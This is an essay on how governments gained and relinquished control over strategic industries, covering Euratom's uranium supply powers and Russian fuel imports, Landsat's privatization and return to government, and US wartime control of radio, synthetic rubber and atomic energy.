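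The Euratom treaty's drafters had almost no nuclear market to study. The supply of nuclear material turned out to be vastly larger than they had expected, according to *Permanence of Powers* (1973), an analysis by Brush, a lawyer at the US Atomic Energy Commission. Natural uranium was soon in surplus on the world market. The United States, which had a near-monopoly on enriched uranium, also agreed to export it for civil use and signed a cooperation agreement with Euratom in November 1958.

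Users have much less reason to pool their buying in a surplus, because they no longer need somebody to divide the supply fairly and each can shop around for a better price. The Commission argued that the system still had a purpose, because buyers could negotiate better as a group with a small number of powerful sellers. This was a reasonable argument, especially for American enriched uranium. But the United States required the name of the user and the intended use for each purchase, and France said that the Agency had never managed to arrange a single contract for several users.

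### How practice moved away from the treaty

The most important change came in the Agency's first year, when a regulation of May 5, 1960, created a simplified procedure for natural uranium. The European Court of Justice's *Case 7/71* (1971) describes how users could negotiate contracts directly with suppliers, as long as they followed the Agency's general conditions and sent it the contract. If the Agency did not object within eight days, the law treated it as having concluded the contract. The treaty's pooled system therefore seems hardly to have operated for natural uranium.

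The Commission and France later disagreed about whether the Agency was still exercising its exclusive right. The Commission said it was, since any contract not submitted to the Agency was void. France replied that the Agency had given up matching supply to demand and had never used its remaining power to reject contracts. In a note from November 1960, the Agency described the regulation as mainly about how to avoid the matching process in certain market conditions, which supports part of the French account.

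France had its own reasons to be unhappy with the system. It did not want to depend on an American monopoly, so it decided to build its own enrichment plant. In 1959 it offered enriched uranium to the Community, but the Commission rejected it because of the price. France complained that the other members preferred to buy at "dumping" prices on the world market and that the Agency gave European producers no preference over foreign ones. The Commission answered that the French plant was meant to supply France's military program.

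Under Article 76 of the Euratom treaty, the Council, where the member governments voted, was supposed to either confirm the treaty's chapter on fuel supply after seven years or adopt new provisions. The seven years ended on December 31, 1964. The Commission proposed amendments a month earlier, but the Council neither adopted them nor confirmed the old rules.

The voting rules help explain this. The Commission said that a simple majority could confirm the chapter, but new provisions needed unanimity, so any government could block a revision. France thought that several members also liked leaving the question open, because it spared them from planning their long-term supplies when there was no crisis, and they could still confirm the old rules if one came.

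In November 1965 France decided unilaterally that the chapter had lapsed. Its atomic energy commission, the CEA, told French companies that the Agency no longer had any authority over them, and began signing contracts directly. It bought about 3.5 metric tons of slightly enriched uranium from Germany, and plutonium from Canada and Italy. The Commission said it learned of these deals mostly through inquiries in 1968, so France had avoided the system for some time without the Agency knowing.

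Europe's later enrichment companies, Urenco and Eurodif, also grew out of agreements between particular countries. The Community owned the enriched uranium they made for civil reactors in Europe, but it did not own or run the plants.

### Why winning in court did not restore the system

The Commission sued France in March 1971. France argued that the supply chapter had expired, and that even if it hadn't, the Commission itself was applying it only as a formality. Brush reports that the German and Dutch versions of Article 76 clearly kept the chapter in force, but the French and Italian versions were less clear.

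In December 1971 the European Court of Justice ruled for the Commission on the main point. It reasoned that the members had given real powers to a Community of unlimited duration and could take them back only if the treaty expressly allowed it. The Council's failure to act could not end those powers. The Court accepted that market conditions might have made the supply system less necessary for a time, but held that the rules were still binding.

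The ruling did not require the Agency to do more than it already did. The case did not challenge the simplified procedure, so France could comply fully by sending its contracts to an Agency that usually let them through. The Court also had no power at that time to fine a country that disobeyed.

The judgment may even have made reform less likely. If the chapter had lapsed, governments would have had to agree on new rules or go without any. Instead the old rules stayed in force, though the Court said they were "only maintained on a temporary basis" until the Council decided otherwise. More than sixty years after the deadline, the Council still hasn't replaced them. According to Wolf, the Euratom treaty has had no substantive amendment because governments disagree strongly about nuclear energy.

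The European Court of Justice later settled another question about Euratom's powers in Ruling 1/78, *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency on the Physical Protection* (1978), which concerned a planned agreement to protect nuclear materials. Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, told Parliament that because of the ruling the Community would have to be associated with its members in accepting the convention, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 17 January 1979 vol 960 cc748-9W* (1979). Governments could not treat the protection of nuclear materials as purely their own responsibility, but the ruling did not directly affect how utilities bought fuel.

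In 2006, the Court held that enrichment counts as "processing" (*Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty*, Times Higher Education, 2006). Contracts to enrich a customer's uranium and return it can therefore fall under the treaty's exception to the Agency's exclusive right, which requires only notification. This is a significant gap in the Agency's control because enrichment is one of the most important steps in making reactor fuel.

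Few people tested the rest of the system in court. Wolf found only 27 cases since 1990 that involved substantial questions of Euratom law, and most were routine actions against countries that had not carried out directives.

### Using the powers again

The Agency's powers became useful again after the Soviet Union broke up. Uranium from the new states was reaching Western markets at about the same time as the United States agreed to buy Russian warhead uranium through USEC. The Agency worried about depending too heavily on former Soviet uranium and began to use its signature on supply contracts to limit purchases.

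In January 1994 the Euratom Supply Agency signed a contract for Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems (KLE), a German nuclear power company, on the condition that the uranium did not come from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. KLE appealed to the European Commission, arguing among other things that the Agency didn't need to put conditions on a contract within the Community because it could refuse contracts for material from outside. The Commission rejected the appeal in its *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994), saying that the Agency was examining each contract individually and had not imposed a rigid quota on all users. KLE went to court and lost in 1997.

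In 1994, governments had also reached an unpublished political agreement, the Corfu Declaration, on quotas for imports of natural and enriched uranium. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *USA calls for release of uranium agreement*, the United States complained at the World Trade Organization that the agreement effectively blocked imports for 80% of the European market for enriched uranium. It demanded the text and details of how the Agency was applying it. The United States had an interest in selling more enriched uranium to Europe, but if its figure is even roughly right, a power that had looked like a formality was now shaping a large market under rules that foreign suppliers could not read.

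The Agency could do this without a new treaty, which would have needed every government's agreement, because it already signed the contracts and only had to start attaching conditions. The simplified procedure had also kept information coming in. A contract was void unless the Agency signed it, so companies had a strong reason to submit their contracts, and the Agency could see where their uranium came from. ITSO, by contrast, lost much of its ability to supervise Intelsat when the company stopped sending it enough information.

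Control lost through disuse is easier to recover than control that has been sold. The United States would have had to buy back or rebuild its enrichment business to recover the control it gave up in 1998, whereas the Agency still had its legal rights, its staff and its place in every transaction. If European companies had followed France's example and stopped submitting contracts, the Agency's powers would probably have been much harder to revive, even with the 1971 judgment.

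The legal basis for Euratom's control is still in place. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (2021) provide for a simplified procedure and a centralized one, and allow the Agency to refuse a contract. Companies can appeal to the Commission, which has upheld the Agency in each of the few appeals so far, according to the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency*.

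### Russian supply since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought back one of the original reasons for the system, dependence on outside suppliers. In 1971 France had told the Court that new European uranium finds had ended the Community's reliance on other countries. By 2023, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Europe imported all its natural uranium, 23% of it from Russia. The right of option on natural uranium mined in the Community now covers almost nothing, so the exclusive right over imports matters even more than it did in 1960.

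Fear of a shortage has also returned. The Euratom Supply Agency's *ESA Annual Report 2024* (2025) warns of growing pressure on uranium supply from geopolitics and a possible rise in demand as countries expand nuclear power.

Imports from Russia have fallen, but not steadily:

| Russian supply to the EU | Earlier figure | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 3,419 metric tons (2023) | 2,346 metric tons |
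| Share of natural uranium | 23% (2023) | 16% |
| Enrichment | 2.45 million SWU (2024) | 2.735 million SWU |

The uranium tonnage for 2025 comes from World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*, and the enrichment figures from S&P Global. Russia's enrichment deliveries rose 12% in 2025, but its market share fell because total deliveries grew faster. Russia still supplied 23% of Europe's enrichment and 24% of its conversion, according to The Northern Miner's *Europe’s Russian uranium reliance grows, Sprott says* (2026).

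These numbers do not measure how strict the Agency has been, because utilities often buy fuel under multi-year contracts. Russian deliveries could continue even if the Agency refused every new contract with a Russian supplier.

On May 6, 2025, the Commission adopted a roadmap for ending Russian energy imports. Its plans for nuclear fuel included trade measures on enriched uranium and restrictions on the Agency signing new contracts for Russian material. The Commission would be using the 1957 power over contracts much as the Agency did in the 1990s, but more openly and probably more strictly. A blanket restriction might be harder to defend in court than the limits on KLE, because the Commission had justified those partly by saying that the Agency judged each contract separately.

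The Commission was still working on the nuclear measures in December 2026 and had set no date for them, according to *В ЕК заявили о продолжении разработки ограничений на импорт ядерного топлива* (2026), a report by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва. Diego Solier, a member of the European Parliament's energy committee, supported a ban but wanted a transition period so that operators could confirm that alternative fuel was suitable and keep reactors running safely. The United States had banned Russian enriched uranium two years earlier, though with waivers.

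Europe's delay in banning Russian nuclear fuel comes more from the difficulty of replacing it than from a lack of legal powers. The Agency can refuse to sign a contract, but it has no enrichment plants and cannot make another supplier's fuel ready for a particular reactor. In the 1990s it limited cheap imports when plenty of other uranium was available. A ban now would affect some utilities that have relied on Russian fuel for decades, and their governments would have to accept the cost and risk of replacing it.

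## Why did the United States privatize Landsat and then take it back?

The United States put a private company in charge of its Landsat earth-observation satellites in 1985, and in 1992 it decided to take the program back. Image sales had never come close to paying for new satellites, and the government could not agree on who should pay the rest. Because the United States still owned the satellites and had kept an archive of their images, Landsat was much easier to recover than uranium enrichment, which the government is now paying private companies to rebuild. The United States was also lucky that a satellite launched in 1984 kept working until 2013.

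### Who used the images

NASA launched the first Landsat in July 1972. Its main instrument recorded visible and infrared light in four bands, and each pixel covered about 80 meters of ground. The Thematic Mapper, which first flew in 1982, reduced this to 30 meters and added bands. Crops, forests and rocks reflect these bands differently, so analysts can tell them apart in images too coarse to show a house. They can also compare images from different years if the series has no gap.

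Landsat images led to the first accurate maps of much of South America, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. One analyst used them to inventory 25 crops across all of California in a week. NASA and other agencies tested whether they could estimate the Soviet grain harvest from space. Geologists used the images to look for minerals, and universities bought more than 25,000 photographs in 1976.

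The US Geological Survey (USGS) kept Landsat images in an archive in South Dakota and sold them for roughly what it cost to make a copy, which was $8 to $50 for a photograph and $200 for a digital tape. Sales brought in about $3 million a year, according to *The Availability of Landsat Data* (Draeger, Holm and colleagues, 1997).

The federal government was the largest customer, but no single agency needed the images enough to pay for the satellites. Williamson (1997), in *The Landsat Legacy*, traces this problem to the 1960s, before the first launch.

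### The move to a private operator

In 1979 President Carter transferred Landsat from NASA to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which ran the country's weather satellites. His officials expected demand to grow until private companies could build and operate their own systems. In the meantime, the White House budget office wanted sales to cover Landsat's operating costs. NOAA thought raising prices five- to tenfold would eventually bring in $30 million to $40 million a year. With steady growth and higher fees from foreign ground stations, it hoped for $140 million a year by 2000.

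President Reagan wanted to move faster on privatization. His administration also tried to transfer the weather satellites to private companies, but foreign governments warned that they would start charging for weather data they had been sharing for free. Both houses of Congress opposed the plan, and it failed.

The Reagan administration tried to privatize Landsat and the weather satellites at about the same time, when the same agency ran both. Weather data had a large, organized group of users and an agency whose job depended on it, whereas Landsat had neither. Three studies for the Commerce Department did not support commercializing Landsat, but the plan met little opposition in Congress. Some of Landsat's supporters helped write it because they feared that Reagan would otherwise shut the program down.

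The *Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984* set the rules for privatizing Landsat. That August, EOSAT, a new company formed by RCA and Hughes Aircraft, won the contract to operate Landsats 4 and 5, set the price of their images, and work with NOAA to develop Landsats 6 and 7. The government would subsidize the new satellites, and EOSAT would contribute some of its own money. The company had to sell unprocessed images to everyone on the same terms.

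### Why sales could not pay for new satellites

NOAA began raising prices before EOSAT took over, and EOSAT raised them further. The figures below come from Draeger and colleagues:

| US sales | 1979 | 1984 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic images sold | 134,482 | 34,964 | 3,623 |
| Average price of an image | $15 | $60 | $150 |
| Digital tapes sold | 2,982 | 5,042 | 9,103 |
| Average price of a tape | $200 | $500 | $1,000 |
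| Revenue | $2.2 million | $4.0 million | $10.0 million |

Some prices rose much more than the average. A large color print that cost $50 in 1980 cost $1,000 in 1990, and a Thematic Mapper tape cost $3,960.

EOSAT was not solely responsible for driving away users, since sales of photographs fell by about three-quarters between 1979 and 1984, while the government was still running the program. Higher prices also raised revenue, as intended, and it more than quadrupled in ten years. The number of digital tapes sold tripled even though their price rose fivefold, probably because the new images were better and computers for processing them had become cheaper.

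Operating Landsat cost an estimated $25 million to $40 million a year, but sales could cover only about $10 million of that. This left nothing for replacing the satellites as they wore out.

A replacement satellite was far more expensive still. In 1992 the estimated cost of developing and launching Landsat 7 and operating it for five years was $880 million, or $176 million per year of use. US sales peaked at $14.6 million in 1991, about 8% of that annual cost. Including all sales reported by foreign ground stations brings the total to only $24 million, and the stations kept much of the money from their own sales.

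To earn $176 million a year from Thematic Mapper tapes at the 1990 price, EOSAT would have had to sell about 44,000 of them. That is nearly five times the number of tapes of all kinds sold in 1989, at four times the average price. A simpler satellite might have been cheaper, but even at a quarter of the cost, EOSAT would have needed three times the revenue of its best year.

Landsat could be very valuable and still earn little, because many of the people who benefited never bought an image. The Centennial of Flight Commission puts its value to the American economy at up to $10 billion a year. A better map or crop forecast can help millions of people, but the satellite's operator can charge only the agency or company that makes it. Many direct users were scientists with small budgets. In 1988, universities bought only about 400 photographs, though they bought more digital tapes than in 1976.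 At a United Nations meeting that year, the heads of remote sensing centers in several Asian countries complained about the cost of images.

### The subsidy disputes

The government was also slow to pay the subsidies that the plan depended on. The administration, Congress and EOSAT argued for years over how to fund the new satellites, and didn't decide until the spring of 1987. They ultimately agreed to build only Landsat 6. The government would pay for most of it, but there was no plan for a successor.

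EOSAT had caused some of the delay by proposing a spacecraft that the Space Shuttle would launch and astronauts could repair in orbit. NOAA agreed in March 1986, but the White House then limited the Shuttle to payloads that really needed it, so NOAA told EOSAT to plan for an ordinary rocket.

Landsat came close to shutting down several times for lack of a few million dollars. In early 1989 NOAA ran out of money to operate Landsats 4 and 5 and told EOSAT to prepare to turn them off. Users protested, and the new Bush administration found emergency funds from other agencies.

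NOAA had little reason to fight for Landsat. It had taken over the program because it knew how to run satellites, but it didn't need images of land for its own work. The congressional committees that funded NOAA weren't very interested in Landsat either. Uncertainty about Landsat's future also hurt sales, because customers did not want to train staff and buy equipment for a service that might disappear.

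### How SPOT and the Gulf War changed opinion

France launched its first SPOT satellite in February 1986. It could show details as small as 10 meters and photograph the same area again within a few days. The French government had developed the system, and a company called SPOT Image sold the pictures. France planned three satellites from the start, partly to show customers that the service would last.

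Landsat's supporters expected SPOT to take EOSAT's customers. EOSAT did blame subsidized foreign systems for some of its losses, but Williamson thinks SPOT Image's energetic marketing increased sales for both companies. SPOT's bigger effect was to make Congress more willing to pay for a public Landsat, because without Landsat 7 a French company, SPOT Image, would control the international market for this kind of image. In Intelsat's case, competition from American companies had instead helped end public control.

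The 1991 Gulf War gave the military a reason to support the program. American planners used Landsat and SPOT images to make up-to-date maps of the Persian Gulf, and could share them with allies because the images weren't secret. Scientists studying climate and land use had also begun to value the archive, which by 1992 held twenty years of comparable images.

By then officials had largely given up on the original plan. In 1990 the head of NOAA told Congress that Landsat could not be commercialized as first intended.

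Congress agreed when it passed the *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992* that October. In the U.S. Code's *§ 5601. Findings*, it concluded that the cost of images had held back scientific and public use, and that Landsat could not be fully commercialized in the foreseeable future. Commercialization remained a long-term goal. NASA and the Defense Department would share responsibility for Landsat 7, and anyone could buy its unprocessed images for the cost of filling the order.

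The Act kept a system for licensing private satellites rather than restoring a state monopoly. In January 1993 the Commerce Department gave the first license to the startup WorldView, and several companies with sharper cameras followed. The government no longer expected to control the field, but it kept some oversight by reserving the right to restrict the companies' images during a crisis.

### How the government took Landsat back

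The government could take over Landsat 7 without buying out EOSAT. The company's contract let it set prices for images from Landsats 1 to 6 but gave it no rights to Landsat 7, according to a report that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote for Congress while the 1992 bills were pending.

The government took longer to regain control of the older satellites, Landsats 4 and 5. In 1994 EOSAT agreed to keep operating them at no cost to the government, in return for the right to keep selling their newer images to the public. EOSAT charged $4,400 for a full Thematic Mapper scene, while federal agencies and approved researchers could buy a scene from the USGS archive for $425. EOSAT's successor gave up the two satellites and its rights to their images in 2001.

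Public management also had problems. Landsat 6 failed to reach orbit in September 1993, while NASA and the Defense Department were arguing about Landsat 7. The military wanted to add a high-resolution camera that would have cost $400 million, and that NASA thought it couldn't afford to operate. The Defense Department withdrew from the program that December. President Clinton gave the program to NASA, NOAA and the Interior Department in 1994, and Landsat 7 launched in 1999.

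Landsat 5 was the only satellite that prevented a gap in the Landsat record in the 1990s. Landsat 4 could send very little data by 1992, and Landsat 5 had outlived its three-year design life several times over by the time its replacement arrived. If Landsat 5 had failed as well as Landsat 6, the 1992 Act could not have prevented a gap of roughly six years.

The government could take Landsat back because it had given up so little of the program. It still owned the satellites, NASA still knew how to procure new ones, and the USGS had kept the archive. Federal agencies were also the main customers and had paid for most of Landsat 6, so EOSAT had no realistic way to continue without them. But officials took the program back only after the Gulf War and SPOT gave them reasons to pay for it.

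Returning Landsat to government control could not fill the gaps in its past record. EOSAT had little reason to record a scene that nobody was likely to buy, so no Landsat images exist for some places and seasons. After October 1992, new Thematic Mapper scenes also entered the national archive only if somebody ordered them. The government had not always looked after the older images well either, and until the late 1980s it kept many tapes in poor conditions at a NASA center in Maryland.

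### Would reliable subsidies have saved the sale?

Some of the history supports the view that the government broke its promises before privatization had a fair chance. The 1984 plan did not assume that EOSAT would cover its costs immediately. Without steady funding, the company could not assure customers that there would be a Landsat 7, yet its US sales grew from $5.8 million in 1985 to $14.6 million in 1991. SPOT's experience suggests that a private seller can do reasonably well if the state reliably pays for the satellites.

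Reliable subsidies would probably have prevented the near-shutdown in 1989 and might have given EOSAT a second satellite. But EOSAT's sales were so far below its costs that the subsidies would have had to continue indefinitely, and privatization was meant to end them by letting a company become profitable. EOSAT would also still have wanted to charge more than many scientists could afford, unless the government had paid it not to.

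The broken promises therefore explain why the arrangement nearly collapsed, but not why it failed to become a business. Public ownership didn't guarantee steady funding either, as the dispute over Landsat 7 showed. The government would have had to pay most of the cost under any owner, and this was easier to justify when the images were cheap and the public could use them widely.

### Free images and another plan to commercialize

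The USGS made the whole archive free in 2008, which NASA's *Open Data* (2025) calls a foundational shift in how people obtain and share earth observations. The USGS had sold about 25,000 scenes in its best year, but users downloaded their millionth free scene in August 2009, less than a year after the archive opened. The change also let the agency drop an expensive billing system, and the cost of distributing a scene fell from dollars to pennies, according to the USGS.

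The increase shows that even a modest price had prevented many uses, though faster internet connections and cheaper computing must also have contributed. The USGS has estimated the benefit at $25.6 billion, which Kiowa County Press' *Trump’s proposed satellite cuts raise questions about the fate of EROS* describes as the return since 2008. That figure estimates the images' value to society, most of which no company could have collected from customers.

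Landsats 8 and 9 together photograph the whole planet every eight days. NASA had planned to follow them with Landsat Next, a group of three satellites. In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed restructuring the mission while NASA looked for cheaper ways to continue the record, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Landsat Next Mission Alternatives Assessment Team (2025), with members from inside and outside the program, then weighed ten designs, including one that combined a government instrument with commercial data. Congress still provided $110 million for Landsat Next in fiscal 2026, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

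In April 2026 the administration went further, requesting $109 million in its 2027 budget for a "phased transition" of Landsat to a commercial solution, with one final government satellite. The House Appropriations Committee instead approved $110 million for Landsat Next, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators proposed more for NASA science than the House did, and that Congress had until December 11 to settle the budget.

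USGS's *Landsat 10* now describes the next mission as a single observatory that would launch in 2031 and pass over each place every 18 days. Its images would remain free. NASA is also testing whether commercial images are good enough to use alongside Landsat's. In October it gave EarthDaily a $3 million order to compare the company's data with Landsat standards, according to *EarthDaily Secures $3 Million NASA Task Order to Advance Landsat Integration* (Faleti, 2026).

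Commercial supply is more plausible now than in 1984, because companies already operate their own imaging satellites. But it could be harder to reverse. EOSAT ran government-owned satellites, so the government could take them back. If NASA eventually buys images from companies that own their satellites, it will have no satellites to reclaim when a supplier fails or raises its prices. It would then need to have kept the right to archive and share the images it had bought, and enough expertise to build a satellite again.

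## What became of emergency state control of rubber, radio and atomic energy?

The US government took control of radio, synthetic rubber and atomic energy in response to urgent dangers, so these cases are a more direct test than Landsat of whether control lasts as long as the danger. Only radio control ended soon after the danger did, when the Navy gave private stations back within sixteen months of the 1918 Armistice. The government kept most of its rubber plants for almost ten years after Japan surrendered, and it began opening atomic energy to private companies while the nuclear danger was still growing.

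### Radio after the First World War

The Navy wanted control of radio before the United States entered the war. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes how Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, asked Congress in December 1916 to buy every commercial station within two years. Daniels complained of duplicated effort and interference between stations, and thought the government should hold the stations before the first hint of war. The main opponent was American Marconi, a British-controlled company that ran the only important commercial radio business in the country.

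The war gave Daniels temporary control without a new law, because a 1912 act already let the President close radio stations or put them to government use in wartime. On April 7, 1917, the day after Congress declared war on Germany, the Navy took over the whole system. It kept the stations it needed, closed the rest, and weeks later was ordered to remove their equipment, according to CIMSEC. Navy Radio's *Engineering Bureau WWI* lists the long-distance stations the Navy seized, including some owned by American, British and German interests.

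Daniels also tried to make the takeover hard to reverse. The Navy bought the coastal stations of Marconi and Federal Telegraph, so by the end of the war the government owned nearly all coastal stations in the country. But it still needed a law to keep competitors out, because Marconi could build new stations once the wartime powers ended.

Daniels asked Congress for a permanent monopoly on radio in December 1918, a month after the Armistice. One congressman accused him of using public money to buy stations after the committee had refused to approve the purchase. The Republicans, who favored private industry, had just won both houses of Congress. On January 16, 1919, the committee voted unanimously to shelve the bill, and in July President Wilson agreed to return the stations to their owners on March 1, 1920.

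By then the Navy was more worried about Britain than Germany. British Marconi was negotiating with General Electric to buy 24 Alexanderson alternators, the best long-distance transmitters of the time. In April 1919 two naval officers, Bullard and Hooper, persuaded General Electric's directors to break off the talks. The company had spent more than $1 million developing the alternator and now had no buyer, so it agreed to consider starting an American radio company that would use the alternator.

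Howeth reports that the Navy's draft agreement promised to urge Congress to give the new company a monopoly. Daniels would not sign without consulting the Cabinet and Congress, and General Electric went ahead without the promise. It bought British Marconi's shares in American Marconi and formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919. All of RCA's directors had to be US citizens, and foreigners could vote no more than 20% of the stock. The board invited the President to nominate a naval officer to present the government's views. The President chose Bullard, who attended 29 of 32 meetings.

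RCA's rights to General Electric's equipment and patents gave it a virtual monopoly on long-distance radio from the United States. The Navy therefore got much of what it wanted, an American company in place of a British one, without owning any part of RCA. A 1922 article in Radio Broadcast magazine argued that it was impractical for the government to run stations as a business that exchanged messages with commercial stations abroad. The British threat may not have justified the Navy's effort, since Hugh Aitken, a historian quoted by Reason, considered the fears of a Marconi monopoly and British imperialism at least exaggerated.

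The Navy kept a small part of the radio business. It still owned most of the coastal stations, and in 1920 Congress let it carry private messages for two years in places without adequate commercial service. Congress extended this permission twice and made it permanent in 1927.

### Why the government kept its rubber plants until 1955

Before the war, more than 95% of the world's natural rubber came from areas within Japan's reach, according to American Affairs. A tank needed a ton of rubber and a battleship needed 75 tons. The government's synthetic rubber program built 51 plants for about a third of the cost of the Manhattan Project. American production rose from 230 tons in 1941 to over a million tons in 1945.

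Oil, chemical and tire companies ran the plants under contract. The program made butadiene, the main ingredient in synthetic rubber, from both alcohol and petroleum. Alcohol plants were cheaper to build and could use surplus crops, while petroleum was cheaper in the long run. Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026) quotes an analysis that casts doubt on whether the United States needed petroleum-based butadiene to win the war. But the petroleum plants became the basis of a commercially successful industry after the war.

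Officials wanted to sell the government's synthetic rubber plants soon after the war. *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for a Senate subcommittee (Solo, 1959), describes a 1946 plan to sell the less efficient plants for whatever buyers would pay and to require buyers of the best plants to keep making rubber. Companies bought several plants whose products had other uses, but too few wanted the main rubber plants, which is partly why the government kept them.

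The U.S. government also had a security reason to keep its rubber plants. The Rubber Act of 1948 called for enough capacity to supply the country in an emergency, but it also said that a competitive private industry would serve national security best. In January 1950, President Truman sent Congress a plan to sell the plants. He signed an extension of the Act that June, one day before North Korea invaded the South.

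Truman (1952) reported that the plants' output had risen from a rate of 270,000 tons a year in January 1950 to 850,000 tons two years later. The government had restarted all its idle plants, but for most of that time production still could not keep up with demand. The shortage would probably have been worse if the 1946 sale had succeeded, because private owners would have had little reason to maintain idle plants once natural rubber was available again.

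Truman asked Congress to wait another two years before selling most of the plants. The government ran them as a single system, and he did not want to risk losing production by breaking it up. He was more willing to sell the two plants that made butyl, a rubber for inner tubes. Demand for butyl was greater than they could supply, and state ownership was holding back new supply because private companies were reluctant to build plants that would compete with a government selling at cost.

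The law that finally ended state ownership dates from August 7, 1953, according to Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), eleven days after the armistice in Korea. The timing suggests the end of the war made a sale easier, but a new administration had also taken office that January. Solo says it had different values from its predecessor and ignored the plans of Truman's advisers for encouraging competition among the buyers.

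Almost all the plants sold in 1955 went to the companies already running them. Only Standard Oil and its affiliates bid for the butyl plants, and all but one of the plants that made general-purpose rubber drew only one bid. The operators knew how the plants worked and often supplied them from refineries next door. The government had also let them build their own patented processes into its plants. Standard Oil claimed rights under 163 butyl patents, so an outsider who bought a plant might have to pay its former operator to use it. Solo could not rule out that the companies had agreed not to bid against each other.

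The buyers accepted a ten-year security clause that required them to make equivalent capacity available within 180 days of a government request. They could take longer if they could not get materials or labor. Solo considered the clause weak because a war would probably cause these shortages. The sales commission relied mainly on commercial demand to keep the plants running, and Solo thought it was probably right. The government continued to administer the clause after the commission closed, according to the American Presidency Project's *Executive Order 10678*.

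Federal rubber research shrank too. The government did not renew its research contracts with the operating companies, and in 1957 it sold its laboratory in Akron, Ohio, to the tire company Firestone.

Canada also failed to find a private buyer for its wartime plant, so it kept the plant in a state-owned company, Polymer, with an independent board. By 1951 Polymer had taken over operations from its private contractors. It developed profitable specialty products and paid dividends to the Canadian treasury. The end of the emergency did not make a sale inevitable. Solo thought the Canadian approach would have suited part of the American industry, but that a single company running all of it would have had too much monopoly power.

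Most natural rubber still came from Southeast Asia in the 1950s, and Truman had warned that communist forces could invade the region at any time. But the United States was now much better protected against losing that supply, because it had a stockpile and a synthetic rubber industry with commercial customers. Of the three cases, rubber is therefore the one where control came closest to lasting until adequate protections were in place. This was partly luck, since officials had tried to sell the plants nine years earlier.

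### Opening atomic energy during the arms race

Congress gave the government much more complete control over atomic energy than it ever had over radio or rubber. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all *fissionable material*, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The Commission also owned every plant that could make enough of this material for a bomb. Nobody else was allowed to make atomic weapons, and the government would not grant patents on inventions useful only for making weapons or the material for them.

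The Act allowed the Commission to license some private uses, but not ones that produced fissionable material. Uranium reactors create plutonium as they run, so this effectively ruled out private nuclear power plants. The Act also stated that it would need revising from time to time, and it required the Commission to report to the President when a civilian use became practical.

The Act barred the United States from exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive uses existed. Congress never made this declaration. In 1954 it rewrote the Act and dropped the condition, three years before governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs the main system of nuclear safeguards.

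The danger had grown greatly since 1946. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in 1953, and the United States was developing far more powerful weapons. According to an Atomic Energy Commission report from early 1954, which the nonprofit ICAAD has published online, weapons production over the next two or three years would emphasize thermonuclear weapons. Two types of warhead for guided missiles were entering the stockpile. The report also describes a draft bill to bring private industry into nuclear power, and the study agreements the Commission was making with companies.

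The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own reactors under license, but the government kept ownership of nuclear fuel. Eisenhower (1954), in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, attributed the change to eight years of great progress. He also welcomed the power to give allies information about using atomic weapons and defending against them. The growing danger was therefore one reason to loosen secrecy, because allies needed to know more about the weapons they might face.

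The monopoly had also partly failed. Congress had wanted it to keep the bomb's materials and secrets from other states, but the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb by 1952, and keeping American companies out of nuclear power could not reverse this. A government may sensibly give up a control that no longer reduces a danger, even if the danger is growing, but the United States still had to stop private reactors from becoming a new source of bomb material.

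In 1964, Congress ended mandatory state ownership of nuclear fuel. President Johnson signed the bill seven weeks before China tested its first atomic bomb, and in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964) he called it the most significant change to atomic energy law since 1954.

According to legal notes on CustomsMobile, Congress in 1964 deleted the law's finding that government ownership of these materials was essential to defense and security, but stated that the government's powers to control and regulate them would not change. It also amended the Act to cover nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others". In *AEC Regulation of Privately Owned Special Nuclear Material* (1966), Lyall Johnson, a Commission official, explained that the law also changed how the Commission regulated and distributed the material.

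When Congress opened the industry, it therefore kept control by replacing government ownership of reactors and fuel with licensing and inspection, which it judged sufficient for civilian uses. The ban on private nuclear weapons is still in force, as are the secrecy rules covering weapons design and the production of bomb material. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024), as amended, still has a section on the ownership of production facilities, although the government has since sold its enrichment business and licensed private plants.

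### Do crises leave government permanently larger?

Robert Higgs, an American economist, argued in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* that wars and depressions have a "ratchet effect," in which government expands quickly during a crisis and shrinks afterward, but not back to its old size. The book, as quoted by Lanke (2014), divides each episode into five stages: normality before the crisis, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality.

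In a later article for Econlib, an economics website, Higgs explains that some emergency powers survive in laws, agency decisions and court rulings, where officials can use them again. Crises can also make people more willing to accept a large government. US government spending rose from 7.5% of GDP in 1913 to 12.1% in 1920, after the First World War ended. By 1960 it was 27%.

Tyler Cowen, another economist, doubts that crises explain most of this growth. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2014), he points out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world. Higgs's own figures support him, since Swedish government spending barely changed between 1913 and 1920, at just under 11% of GDP, but reached 64% by 1996. The objection is less damaging to the more modest claim that crises are one of several causes of growth.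 Higgs accepts in the article that industrialization, ideology and democracy all made governments larger.

Higgs's thesis is about government as a whole, so the end of one control does not disprove it. He distinguishes government's size from its scope (the number of matters it tries to influence) and its power to compel people. A government can shrink by selling factories while keeping its power over the companies that buy them.

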